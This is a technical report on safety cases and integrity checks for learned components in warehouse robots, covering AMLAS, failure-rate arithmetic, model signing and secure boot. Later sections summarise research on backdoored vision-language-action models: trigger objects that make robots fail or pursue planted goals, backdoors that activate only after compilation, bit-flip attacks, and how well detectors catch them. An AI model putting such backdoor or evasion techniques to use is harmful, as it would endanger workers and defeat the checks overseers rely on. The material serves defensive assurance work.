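*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes five standard steps for such arguments, which other researchers identified by analysing real safety cases. The fragment uses three of them. Concretion makes a vague claim exact, decomposition splits a claim into parts, and evidence incorporation supports a claim directly with a result. The fourth, substitution, replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about an equivalent thing. The developers need this step if they tested the detector on an office computer and the robot runs it on a smaller chip. The fifth is calculation, such as working out an overall miss rate from the rates for each group.

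The question about someone lying on the floor is the most damaging. If the argument leaves out a group of people, the main claim can be false even when all the evidence is excellent. A good case therefore includes a separate claim that the list of groups is complete, supported by its own evidence, such as accident records and interviews with warehouse staff.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS, from the University of York, is the best-known method for building such a case around a learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, which run alongside the model's development. Each stage produces evidence and ends with part of the argument, written by filling in a pattern that AMLAS supplies. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to a pedestrian detector for emergency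 braking and counts 34 pieces of safety evidence.

The first stage, scoping, starts from the hazards of the whole robot. Engineers describe the robot, its surroundings and the component's job, then set the safety requirements the component has to meet. These do not mention machine learning yet. For example, the component might have to detect anyone near the moving arm and locate them correctly. If another part of the robot already provides some of the protection, the component can provide less. AMLAS takes the hazard analysis as given, so someone has to justify it separately. York has since published a method for that, SACE, which has eight stages and covers the whole system in its environment (Lloyd's Register Foundation, *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*).

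In the second stage, engineers turn these requirements into ones they can measure on a model, which must always cover both performance and robustness. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector that has to locate a feature to within 5 pixels and identify people with an accuracy of at least 0.93, whatever their pose. Engineers must also produce evidence that the requirements are the right ones, for example by simulating a robot whose detector makes exactly the errors that the requirements permit and checking whether the robot hits anyone. A detector with an accuracy of 0.93 would probably do badly in such a simulation of the warehouse.

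In the third stage, the developers write and justify requirements for the data's relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. For the example robot, relevance would mean images from the height of its own camera, and completeness would mean images from every aisle and light level. Accuracy concerns the labels, and balance would require enough crouching people among the standing ones. The team then produces separate data sets for development, internal testing and verification, with a log of how it collected them and a check against the requirements. The check can be laborious. An example with 43 types of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction has 16,856 combinations, and the team has to say which ones are missing and why that is acceptable. Label accuracy also affects performance. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for eye disease whose errors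 fell by 30% when three specialists settled their disagreements over the labels instead of taking a majority vote.

Training, the fourth stage, must produce the model, a log of the developers' decisions, and the internal test results. If the model fails in bright sunlight, for instance, the developers may have to go back and collect more sunny images.

For verification, a separate team tries to make the model fail, using data that the developers have never seen. The data must stay hidden because developers can always train a model to get a particular image right, but it may still get similar images wrong. The team must produce a result for every requirement and a log of how it kept the data hidden. It may use mathematical proofs as well as tests, but Hawkins and colleagues warn that some proofs have little bearing on real conditions. For example, a proof that the detector's answer stays the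 same if no pixel changes by more than 0.06 does not show how well the detector will work in rain.

In the last stage, deployment, engineers put the model into the real system. They must produce test results for realistic scenarios and a log of the errors they expect, with a safe response to each. The robot also has to check the assumptions behind the safety case while it runs.

One example from this stage shows why a safety case needs a reader who looks for its flaws. A detector has to be right 80% of the time but cannot achieve this on single frames, so the car uses the majority result from several consecutive frames. If a detector is right in 80% of frames and its errors are independent, a majority of five frames is right 94% of the time. But a worker in dark overalls looks much the same in five frames from the same half-second, so the detector may well miss the worker in all five. An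 assessor should ask how often the detector misses a person altogether, rather than how often it is wrong about a single frame.

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* lists three published examples, none of which is a robot that works beside people: the emergency brake, a satellite system that detects wildfires, and an AI system that advises on treating sepsis.

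### Learned control and foundation models

AMLAS was mainly for models that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to control a machine by trial and error, guided by a reward. Plans for training, internal testing and verification replace AMLAS's three data sets, because the model generates its own data as it acts.

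In a test of this approach, a simulated delivery vehicle had to reach a goal, avoid an obstacle and spend little time in unsafe zones. The developers ran 1,000 trials. The verification team ran 500 general trials and then 250 in which the vehicle started close to the obstacle.

| Measure | Requirement | Developers' trials | General verification | Starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reach the goal | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
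| Time in unsafe zones (steps) | at most 20 | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 |
| Missions that end in a collision | at most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the general trials but failed two of the three requirements in the targeted ones, so Imrie and colleagues advise going back to the plans in the third stage. This is a good argument for a separate verification team. A hostile assessor could also object that even the general trials do not show that the vehicle met the requirement to stay in an unsafe zone for no more than 20 steps. The reported figure of 15.51 is an average, so many missions may have gone well over 20. The success rates are also too close to 60% to support a firm conclusion with so few trials.

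The mathematical version of the requirements contains another error. It numbers a collision as outcome 2 and reaching the goal as outcome 3, but then requires outcome 2 in at least 60% of missions and outcome 3 in at most 10%, so a vehicle would have to crash in most missions to pass. The reported results make sense only if the two outcome numbers are swapped, so the mistake is probably in the write-up rather than the check.

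Other work extends safety cases to foundation models, large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. Paterson, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, propose an argument about the whole system, meant to work for both narrow and general-purpose AI. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) deals with vision-language-action models that drive cars, using one called SimLingo. York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy reports new funding to study how the most advanced AI models could be safe in fully self-driving vehicles (*2025 news*, 2025). Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, still call the debate about safety cases for such models "nascent".

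The data stage would be very hard for the model that moves the example robot's arm, because the model's original developer trained it on a huge collection of pictures and text, and the integrator cannot log how another company collected them. The integrator would do better to argue that the conventional safety channel keeps people safe whatever the model does. A safety case can include that argument, so manufacturers can use both a safety case and a safety channel. They can reserve the detailed argument about data and testing for the person detector.

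### The ExamAI proposal for machinery

ExamAI, a German project on testing and auditing AI, looked at how safety cases could work for factory machines. Adler and Klaes, who took part, found a gap in the European rules. The Machinery Directive requires that a fault in the control software not lead to a hazardous situation. The harmonised standards explain how to meet this requirement for software that people program in detail, but not for machine learning. So a manufacturer that uses a learned component for a safety function can hardly show that it complies with the standards. Adler and Klaes worry that this could keep even machines that would make work safer off the market.

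Under their proposal, the manufacturer first argues that ordinary software could not reasonably do the model's job, and then that the design limits the harm when the model fails. The manufacturer next claims, for each model, that the developers have made dangerous failures as unlikely as is reasonably practicable and that the remaining probability meets a stated target. Both claims are necessary because the best detector that anyone can build may still be too poor to meet the target, and a detector may meet its target even though a cheap improvement would have prevented half of its misses.

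The proposal also divides the safety case among companies. A camera supplier might guarantee that its detector finds workers if the lens is clean and the light is above a certain level. The robot maker then has to show that the robot maintains both conditions, or pass them on to the warehouse as restrictions on use.

The project discussed this in a workshop with experts from industry, the German statutory accident insurers, commissions for work safety and standardisation, and national, European and international working groups on safety and AI. Participants raised concerns about trade secrets and cost. A supplier can hide the details of its part of the safety case, but then the robot maker's engineers, who may know more about warehouses, cannot check it for mistakes. A safety case lets engineers concentrate on the work that makes the robot safer, but a checklist needs less thinking and can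 be quicker and cheaper. Participants also noted that competing guides, including AMLAS and the project's own proposal, structure the argument differently.

ExamAI recommended trial projects in which companies could test the approach, and public support for writing standards. It also called for a change of culture, with safety engineers relying less on checklists and AI developers becoming more rigorous. In 2022, Adler and Klaes found that machinery makers hardly used safety cases and that the draft of TR 5469 was moving towards rules instead, though the published report allows for both.

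### Joining the argument to a failure rate

The claim that a detector misses at most 1 in 1,000 people needs a calculation beneath it. In 2021, Dong and colleagues proposed one that combines how a model behaves with how people will use it. They divide all possible inputs into small cells. For each cell i, they estimate Op_i, the probability that the next input comes from that cell, and λ_i, the probability that the model gets such an input wrong. The overall probability of an error is then

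λ = Σ Op_i λ_i

Suppose 90% of the robot's images show empty aisles, with an error rate of 0.1%, and 10% show people, with an error rate of 2%. The overall rate is 0.29%. In a busier warehouse where 20% of the images show people, it rises to 0.48%, although the model's weights are the same. The failure rate therefore depends on where the model is used as well as on the model itself, which supports arguing each system's safety separately.

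Dong and colleagues first tried the method on a simple problem, sorting points in a square into two classes, using 62,500 cells. The model got 1.8% of its test points wrong, but the method gave an error rate of only 0.49%. If a cell contains no labelled points, the method treats the model's most common answer there as correct. This is questionable because a model that is wrong throughout such a cell would get a perfect score for it. Dong and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest having people label more of the data.

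The published confidence limit is also inconsistent with the published variance. The paper reports a mean of 0.004891, a variance of 0.000004 and an upper limit of 0.004899 at 97.5% confidence. Its formula for the limit adds 1.96 standard deviations to the mean. The square root of 0.000004 is 0.002, so the limit should be about 0.0088. The formula gives the published limit only if the number listed as the variance is the standard deviation. Either the column heading is wrong or the true limit is nearly twice the published one.

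Images have far too many possible cells, so the researchers sampled small regions around the images they had collected. Their main case study was a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and other equipment. They traced how misidentifying an object could lead the vehicle to take a wrong path and come too close to the equipment. They wanted to set an acceptable rate for this by comparing the vehicle with human divers and remote operators, but they lacked accident rates for both. The argument therefore had a method for calculating the failure rate but no agreed target.

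They also tested a real wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs. Training on deliberately misleading images had made the underwater model more reliable, but it lowered the wheeled robot's average precision from 0.98 to nearly 0.81 and risked making it less reliable overall. An assessor should therefore not accept a recommended training method as evidence by itself.

Later work has continued to support safety cases with probability models. Imrie and colleagues used 5,000 trials of their delivery vehicle to build a simplified model of its behaviour, and calculated a success rate of 60.4% from it. But in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) still describe gaps between the assurance available for AI-based systems and that for conventional ones, and expect a combination of new techniques only to "go some way" towards reducing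 them.

### The evidence file for a person detector

The safety case for the speed limiter's firmware would contain its requirements, the reviewed code, the test results and a record of the approved version. The person detector's safety case would need the same for its ordinary code, a record of where its weights came from, and the following evidence.

| Item | Contents for the person detector | Question it answers |
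|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Aisles, light levels, camera height, workers' clothing | Where may the robot rely on the detector? |
| Data origin and coverage | Sources of the images, labelling rules, number of images for each combination of conditions | Did the developers train and test it on scenes like these? |
| Performance by subgroup and condition | Miss rates by posture, clothing, body size, wheelchair use and light | Who is most likely to go undetected? |
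| Robustness | Miss rates as blur, dirt and glare increase | How bad can the image get before the detector fails? |
| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | How often smoke, fog or strange objects make the robot slow down | Does the robot react when it leaves its operating conditions? |
| Known failures | Each type of miss, its likely cause and the robot's response | What happens when the detector is wrong? |
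| Monitoring in use | Counts from working robots, with limits that trigger a review | Are the claims still true in this warehouse? |

An overall score can hide a high miss rate in a subgroup. Suppose the detector misses 40 of 10,000 people in its test images. If 200 of the 10,000 are crouching and they account for 30 of the misses, the miss rate is 15% for crouching people and about 0.1% for everyone else. Training data can also be unbalanced. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for detecting kidney failure, where 93.6% of the training data came from men.

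A safety case should state robustness results as limits that a warehouse manager can check, such as a maximum amount of dirt on the lens, rather than as limits on the change in pixel values.

Unfamiliar inputs can be hard to detect. A common approach compares each new image with the training data and raises an alarm if it differs too much. This should work for smoke, which changes the whole image. But a worker in dark overalls behind a trolley changes only a small part of a familiar aisle, so the robot may miss the worker and also treat the image as normal. The safety case should therefore report separately how often the alarm goes off for images in which the detector missed someone.

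For monitoring in use, Adler and Klaes recommend safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims in the safety case. The example robot could record every time its laser scanners trigger a stop while the detector reports nobody, and a technician could check the images for people. If the scanners stop the robot for 50,000 people a month and the detector is supposed to miss at most 1 in 1,000, the technician should find no more than about 50 misses a month. This check is easy to run, but it does not cover people whom the scanners also fail to detect. To find those, the manufacturer would need another source, such as ceiling cameras or workers' reports of near misses.

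### Bias and the skills of assessors

The manufacturer writes the safety case, usually after spending a lot of money on the robot, and wants to conclude that the robot is safe. Critics fear that confirmation bias may lead engineers to collect evidence that supports the claim and stop looking before they find evidence against it. A long, well-organised argument may then make a weak conclusion look stronger. The delivery vehicle's results used an average in place of a maximum, which shows how easily an error can go unnoticed even when the researchers have no commercial interest.

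The hidden data and separate verification team in AMLAS help find mistakes in a safety case, as do indicators that can prove a claim wrong after the robot goes into use. But the verification team starts from the same requirements as the developers, so if nobody thought of a person lying on the floor, both teams will probably leave that situation out. The indicators may reveal the mistake only after someone has been in danger.

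Checklists can also be biased, since a manufacturer can carry out every item in the way most likely to give a good result. But an item about people on the floor stays on the list even if the manufacturer would prefer not to think about it. The lists in the standards should be the minimum, and the safety case should cover everything specific to the robot and the site. The assessor should also design some of the tests and run them in the actual warehouse.

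That requires capable assessors. Participants in the ExamAI workshop raised the problem that auditors may reach different verdicts on the same case, because there are no objective criteria for accepting one. Researchers have proposed ways to calculate how much confidence an argument deserves, but Adler and Klaes cite a review that found "no plausible justification" for basing decisions about critical systems on them. A similar difficulty arose when the US Federal Aviation Administration proposed letting applicants show three broad properties instead of following a detailed aviation standard. Tambon and colleagues note that this approach is harder to enforce without a clear checklist, and in 2021 it did not seem to be in wide use.

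Assessing a learned safety function takes expertise in both safety engineering and data science. According to Adler and Klaes, both fields are short of people, and those with a rich background in both are extremely rare. Their claim comes from a discussion among stakeholders, not a survey, so it does not show how many assessors could do the job. It is still a serious objection, because the approach depends on someone finding the flaws in the safety argument.

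Patterns such as those in AMLAS should help assessors learn where the weak points usually are. Two specialists can also work together, so neither needs to know everything. The ExamAI trial projects would give both practice on real machines before much depends on their judgement.

Safety cases often run to several hundred pages, and *LLMs as Judges* proposes using language models to help review them. A good model could recalculate every confidence limit and check that each claim has the right kind of evidence, which would probably have caught the slips in the two worked examples. But if the manufacturer used the same model to write the case, it may overlook the same problems it missed when writing. An assessor would still have to check whether the case describes the warehouse correctly, for instance by asking the night shift how often someone crouches behind a trolley.

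## Whether an unaltered model file shows that the model can be trusted

The measured miss rate in a safety case is useful only if engineers can reliably show that the robot runs the same files the assessor examined. They have good ways to do this for firmware, and the same methods work for model weights. It is much less clear how far matching files justify trust in the model when nobody could check the weights against a specification.

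### How a robot checks its firmware

Suppose the maker of the example robot's safety controller has finished release 4.2 of the firmware and wants every controller to run exactly that release.

The maker starts by calculating the file's hash. The hash function SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, and changing one bit of the file gives a completely different number. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. Sending the hash with the file is not enough to show that the file is unaltered, because an intruder who changed the file could replace the hash as well.

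The maker therefore signs the hash with a private key that never leaves the company. Each controller holds the matching public key, which can only verify signatures, so someone who extracts it from a controller can't sign a false release.

Secure boot repeats the check whenever the controller starts. The first program to run, called the root of trust, is stored in memory that nobody can rewrite. It verifies the signature of the next program before starting it, and each later program does the same, up to the safety program. If a check fails, the controller does not start and the brakes stay on.

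The controller also verifies the signature of every update before installing it, but old releases have valid signatures too. If release 4.1 had a security hole, an intruder could reinstall 4.1 and use the hole. The controller therefore keeps a version counter that can only go up, and refuses any release with a lower number.

Remote attestation lets a fleet operator check a robot from a distance. The operator's server sends a random number, and a protected chip in the robot signs that number together with the hashes recorded when the robot last started. The server then compares the hashes with the approved ones. Because the number is new each time, an altered robot cannot pass the check by resending an answer from before it was altered.

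Because prevention can fail, *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018), written for the US standards institute NIST, also recommends that devices be able to detect unauthorised changes and recover from attacks quickly and securely. A safety controller might keep a protected backup of its firmware for recovery.

Many devices in a robot have their own firmware. TechTarget's *How can platform firmware be protected from attacks* points out that a platform with parts from several makers may need several independent roots of trust. On the example robot, even a flawless check of the safety controller gives no assurance about the motor drives. Some robots already have much of this protection. The survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) describes one with separate encryption keys for each device and signed hash trees for its firmware. A hash tree contains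 a hash for each block of a file, so a device can verify one block at a time.

### The same checks on weights

Model weights can be hashed like any other file. A model usually consists of several files, so the signing program lists each file and its hash in a manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes. The developer then signs the manifest. For the example robot's movement model, the list would include the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which turns the instruction into numbers. Verifying these files together stops anyone from combining the approved weights with a different tokenizer.

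OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, is an open format for signing AI models. The project released version 1.0 of its signing software in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*) and introduced the format in June (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). One reason OpenSSF gives for signing models is that the team that trains a large model is generally not the team that uses it, and this applies directly to robots.

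More companies that distribute models are using the format. NVIDIA signs each model version with it. HiddenLayer, a security company that helps lead the project, reports that NVIDIA's NGC catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting it. Sigstore still classed the software as an alpha version in late 2025 (*model-signing 1.1.1*, 2025).

Verifying a download shows only that the right files reached the integrator's office. The robot has to verify them again whenever it starts, using a program that secure boot has already checked. This takes longer than verifying firmware because model files are larger. *LoopQ* (Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin, 2026) reports that the movement model π0.5 has 3.36 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up 6.7 GB, so a computer that hashes 1 GB a second needs about seven seconds to check them. That delay is acceptable at the start of a shift, but the robot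 cannot repeat the whole check before every movement.

A signature identifies the files and the key that signed them. It doesn't record how the developer made the model, so developers are adding other records. In the OMS project discussion *OMS model signature and other attestations*, the contributor ralphbean distinguishes the signature from build provenance, which describes how someone produced the model, and from an AI bill of materials, which lists the model's training datasets, the models it started from and its software components. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) sets out maturity levels for companies that adopt model signing. According to the same paper, the OpenSSF software covers signatures, and its developers aim to add signed provenance in later releases.

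### Checked firmware and sampled weights

The example robot's speed limiter receives two yes-or-no signals and a measured speed. If the speed is a 16-bit number, there are 262,144 possible inputs. Ignoring timing, a computer could try them all in about a second. Engineers can also prove the limiter correct. After either check, a valid signature shows that the robot has a program that meets its requirement for every input.

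A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so the number of possible images has more than 362,000 digits. Developers who test the person detector on 10,000 images have checked a tiny fraction of them. A valid signature shows that the robot has the model that did well on those 10,000 images, but not how the model will respond to others.

Those who want to admit models under adapted standards can reply that engineers also test much certified firmware on only a sample of its inputs, since most programs have far more possible inputs than the limiter. This reply is quite strong for unintentional faults. If a detector misses people in 1 of every 1,000 ordinary scenes, a test on 10,000 randomly chosen scenes should reveal about ten misses, and the chance of seeing none is about 1 in 22,000. A valid signature then shows that the model in the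 warehouse is the one tested in the laboratory, so the test result is useful there too.

The reply is much weaker if someone has deliberately put a fault where the tests will not reach it. A reviewer can look for such a fault in source code, for example a line that switches off the limiter on a certain date. Google (2025), explaining its work on model signing, calls models "an uninspectable collection of weights" and describes verifying their integrity and origin as a first step towards trust.

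### Backdoors that pass ordinary tests

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as an object in the camera image or a word in the instruction.

*BadVLA* (Zhou, Tie and colleagues, 2025) found that vision-language-action models with a backdoor failed nearly every task when the trigger was visible, but did almost as well as the original models when it was not. *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) found that an ordinary object could make π0 carry out a planted goal in 97% of trials and OpenVLA in 58%, with almost no loss on normal tasks.

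The developer of such a model may be honest. All the backdoors for these models known in late 2025 came from corrupted training data, according to *AttackVLA* (2025). *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, warns that a small proportion of false examples in a massive dataset can be enough to plant a backdoor. Developers who train on a public collection of robot demonstrations may therefore produce a model with a backdoor, test it thoroughly and sign it in good faith. The signature will verify on every robot because nobody has changed the file.

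If none of the 10,000 test scenes contains the trigger, the model can pass them all, and another 10,000 scenes of the same kind would not reveal the backdoor. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues also say in their ethics statement that a backdoor goes undetected if the trigger never occurs in testing. The signature protects the backdoor along with the rest of the model, so an update that removed the backdoor without the developer's approval would fail the file integrity check.

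Researchers planted these backdoors themselves, mostly in simulated robots, so the results do not show how often real attackers try this. An attacker who wants to hurt one person has easier methods. The risk is greater when many companies train on the same public data and the trigger is something common, because one corrupted dataset could then affect thousands of robots without the attacker going near them.

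A backdoor's effect on the certificate also depends on the model's job. A conventional safety channel protects against movements toward a planted goal as it does against any other bad movement by the arm, although it would not stop the robot from leaving solvent beside a heater. A backdoor in the person detector would be worse if the arm may keep moving whenever the detector reports nobody, because a worker carrying the trigger would have no protection. The case for using the detector in the safety function must therefore address corrupted data, while the case for an untrusted model behind a safety channel mostly does not need to.

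### What defences and detection tests achieve

Simple precautions have done little to stop backdoor attacks. In *BadVLA*, compressing the camera images or adding noise to them left the attack's average success rate above 94%, and training the model further on a new set of tasks left it above 90%. An integrator that retrains a downloaded model on pictures of its own warehouse should not assume that this removes a backdoor.

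Another defence is to monitor the model while the robot works. *TMT* (2026) describes a detector that its developers fit to normal runs, without examples of a trigger. The detector calculates two scores from the model's internal numbers. One measures how much the numbers entering the main network differ from the normal pattern, and the other measures how unusually the numbers change from one layer to the next. Either score can raise an alarm.

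The researchers tested the detector on three backdoors, all in the same model. For the runs with unfamiliar tasks, the detector had been given normal runs of only three other tasks.

| Backdoor | Effect of the trigger | Unfamiliar tasks: caught | Unfamiliar tasks: false alarms | Familiar tasks: caught | Familiar tasks: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | The robot fails its task | 100% | 0.6% | 100% | 1.6% |
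| GoBA | The robot pursues a planted goal | 83% | 8.6% | 95% | 0.6% |
| DropVLA | The gripper opens | 74% | 0% | 100% | 1.3% |

The ten other methods in the comparison had the most difficulty with planted goals in unfamiliar tasks. A robot that smoothly picks up the wrong box looks much like one that picks up the right box. The best of the ten caught 43% of the runs with a trigger, but it also raised an alarm in 43% of the normal runs, so its alarms did not help distinguish the two.

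These are good results for a new method, but they would give only limited support to a safety certificate. At a false alarm rate of 8.6% in normal runs, a robot that does 1,000 unfamiliar tasks a day would stop unnecessarily 86 times, and its operators would soon no longer take the alarm seriously. The score for changes between layers also depends on an earlier incident, because the detector chooses which layers to monitor after it has flagged and confirmed a run with a trigger in a familiar task. Without that score, it caught only 15% of the gripper attacks in unfamiliar tasks, so a fleet that has never experienced an attack would probably start with much weaker protection.

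A test on a real arm went better, detecting every planted goal with no false alarms, but it covered only two unfamiliar tasks with 30 runs each. The same researchers also tried to remove the backdoors. With the trigger present, success on the original tasks rose from below 1% to between 92% and 96%. Their method trains the model on pairs of images with and without the trigger, so developers can use it only if they know the trigger.

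In the example robot, such a detector is best used as an extra precaution that can slow or stop the arm. It should not be taken as proof that a model is clean.

### What records of data and training add

A bill of materials becomes very useful once someone has found a problem. If a university discovers false demonstrations in a public collection of robot data, an integrator with good records can find every model that used the collection, and every robot that runs one of those models, in an afternoon. Without records, the integrator would have to ask each supplier and rely on people's memories.

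Records also make some kinds of tampering harder. If the developer hashes each dataset on arrival and signs the list of hashes, any demonstrations added later will cause a mismatch. An assessor can compare the list with the data section of the evidence file and ask about any source that appears in only one of them.

A model's bill of materials can be accurate even when the dataset it lists is corrupted. If the false demonstrations were already in the dataset when the developer downloaded it, the recorded name, date and hash will all be correct. The bill of materials also tends to be least detailed for the model that the developer started from, because another company trained it.

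One of the best checks on firmware does not work for model weights. If a company publishes its source code and the exact tools it used, a second company can compile the code again and compare the hashes. If they match, nobody has added anything between the source and the finished file. Training can produce different weights even from the same data, so a different hash after retraining would not show whether anyone had tampered with the model. The second company could compare how the two models behave on test images, but this would not reveal a backdoor unless the images included its trigger. Anyone checking how a model was trained therefore has to rely on logs and trust whoever kept them.

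### How weak firmware exposes the weights

Even a clean, well-tested model can be replaced if the software beneath it is insecure. In September 2025, IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reported flaws that gave an intruder complete control of several walking robots from the Chinese maker Unitree. The attack worked over a short-range radio link and could spread from one robot to the next on its own. According to NIST's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an official US record of the vulnerability, the affected models share firmware.

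Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, examined Unitree's G1 humanoid and found several weaknesses, including a secret key that was the same on every unit. They still judged the robot's security architecture the most mature they had seen in commercial robotics. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), another study of the G1, rated its security B+ and reports a failed attempt to break an encryption layer tied to the robot's hardware. An intruder can evidently use one shared key to get into a robot whose design is mostly secure.

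Another weakness, in Unitree's firmware updates, became known in February 2026. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), the updates' protection depends on key material that an attacker can obtain, so a robot may accept an altered update. The weakness appeared to affect all of Unitree's products at the time, though nobody had publicly documented a way to insert altered firmware into the update process. AHA!, the group that discovered it, estimated its severity at 7.8 out of 10 in its own *CVE-2026-1442* (2026). Public-key signatures avoid this problem because the robot doesn't need to hold the key that creates them.

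An intruder with complete control of a robot's main computer could replace the model's weights and switch off the program that verifies them, so a model signature is only as dependable as the secure boot underneath it. Signing the firmware more carefully would not have been enough to protect Unitree's robots in 2025, because the flaws that gave control of them were in the company's own releases. A robot could therefore be open to takeover even if all its files are unaltered.

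An intruder on the AI computer can do less damage if the safety channel runs on a separate controller with its own root of trust. The intruder can then do no more than a very bad model could, which the channel has to withstand anyway. This holds only if the AI computer cannot reprogram the safety controller. A shared maintenance connection, or an update service that delivers firmware to both, could let an intruder reach the safety controller.

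### When the same weights behave differently

A signature covers the stored model file, but the robot's behaviour comes from a long series of calculations on a particular chip. Several things can change those calculations even when the developer considers the model unchanged.

Developers often store a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it fits on the robot's computer. In *VLAQuantBench*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in 94,574 simulated runs. One model, OpenVLA-OFT, completed 100% of a set of tasks in its original form and 99.5% with its weights in 8 bits. When the researchers also rounded the intermediate results to 8 bits, it completed 36%. The completion rate of another model, X-VLA, hardly changed when they did the same to it.

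There was no simple rule for predicting such losses. Compressing 126 layers of π0.5 more severely cut success to 7%, but compressing another 41 layers as well raised it to 70.5%. Keeping a single layer of OpenVLA-OFT at its original precision brought success almost back to normal. These losses support the aviation rule of verifying a model again after conversion. The compressed file has a new hash and needs a new signature, so new tests could conveniently be required at the same time.

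Those tests need to be varied. Bukhari and colleagues found that some compressed models showed no significant loss on the standard tasks but lost 1.5 to 4.3 percentage points when the scenes changed, for example in lighting or camera angle. One compressed version of π0.5 did well until a single camera image produced a number too large for the computer's number format and crashed the program. An earlier comparison of its outputs with the original model's had not revealed the problem.

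Compilation translates a model into fast instructions for a particular chip. This changes the results because compilers rearrange sums to save time, and computers round after each step. For example, if a computer that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100 and then adds another 0.4, it rounds down to 100 each time. If it first adds 0.4 and 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, tested three compilers and never got exactly the same numbers before and after compilation. The differences were tiny, and the models' decisions agreed on all the randomly chosen inputs.

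Researchers who deliberately searched for inputs on which a model and its compiled version reach different decisions found them for 31 of 100 popular models. They also showed that someone could build a model whose backdoor works only after compilation, and four backdoor detectors did not flag the uncompiled version. An assessor should therefore examine the compiled model on the robot's own chip, even if the developer has already tested the original.

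Changing the chip has similar effects. Bukhari and colleagues ran identical files on three processors. Average success stayed about the same, but only 90% to 99% of individual runs had the same outcome. Small differences grow during a task because each movement changes the next camera image. This variation matters less for a certificate if its claim concerns the average. But a developer who has watched the robot handle a difficult scene correctly on one processor cannot promise the same outcome on another.

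Speed can change more than accuracy does. On one processor, a compressed π0.5 ran 1.12, 1.26 or 6.8 times slower than the original, depending only on which low-level routines did the arithmetic. If a software update slowed the person detector by the same factor of 6.8, from 30 to 204 milliseconds, someone walking at 1.6 m/s would come 28 cm closer before the robot reacted.

Weights can also change in memory after the robot has verified the file. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that three deliberately chosen bit changes cut one model's success in simulation from 88% to 0%, while 300 random changes left it at 80%. Models that generate movements differently, such as π0, took roughly 100 to 300 chosen changes. Ordinary memory faults are random, so they look much less dangerous than an attack. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FlipVLA*,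 report that changing a small number of bits can plant a backdoor without retraining. In both studies the researchers altered the weights directly, but an attacker would have to reach the right places in a working robot's memory.

Secure boot would not detect changes to the weights in memory, because the stored file still has the right hash. Error-correcting memory repairs many single faults, and the robot could use a hash tree to recheck its weights block by block while it works. Designers can also concentrate protection on the weights that matter most. Gao and colleagues kept the success rate at 60% after 100 chosen changes by protecting 3.1% of one model's weights.

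### The contents of a signed release

A signature on the weights alone leaves out most of the things that can change the robot's behaviour. The release for the person detector should cover at least these parts:

| Part | Contents | A change that the weights' signature would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The compressed and compiled version that the robot runs | The developer signs the original, and a supplier compresses it later |
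| Preprocessing | Code that crops, resizes and colours the images | An update swaps the red and blue channels |
| Runtime | Compiler, libraries, drivers and type of chip | A new library makes the detector several times slower |
| Settings | The score that counts as a person, time limits and the response to errors | Someone raises the required score from 0.5 to 0.9 to avoid needless stops |
| Calibration | Position, angle and focus of each camera | A forklift knocks a camera two degrees out of line |

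The manifest should list all of these together, and the remote attestation report should include their hashes. If a site changes one part, the robot no longer matches the approved release, and the operator can see that before the next shift. The robot can also rerun the model on the developer's reference images each time it starts. This takes little time and would catch the swapped colours or a badly compiled model, but it would not reveal a backdoor.

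Calibration needs separate treatment because it differs from robot to robot. The developer can sign the permitted range of values, and the technician who measures the cameras can sign the values for that robot with a different key. The signature only proves that nobody has edited the numbers. If a camera is two degrees out of line, the robot will place a person 10 metres away about 35 cm from their true position, even though the stored calibration file still matches its hash. To detect this error, the robot has to check its cameras against an object in a known position, such as a marker on the wall of its charging station.

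## Whether a low enough failure rate can be shown

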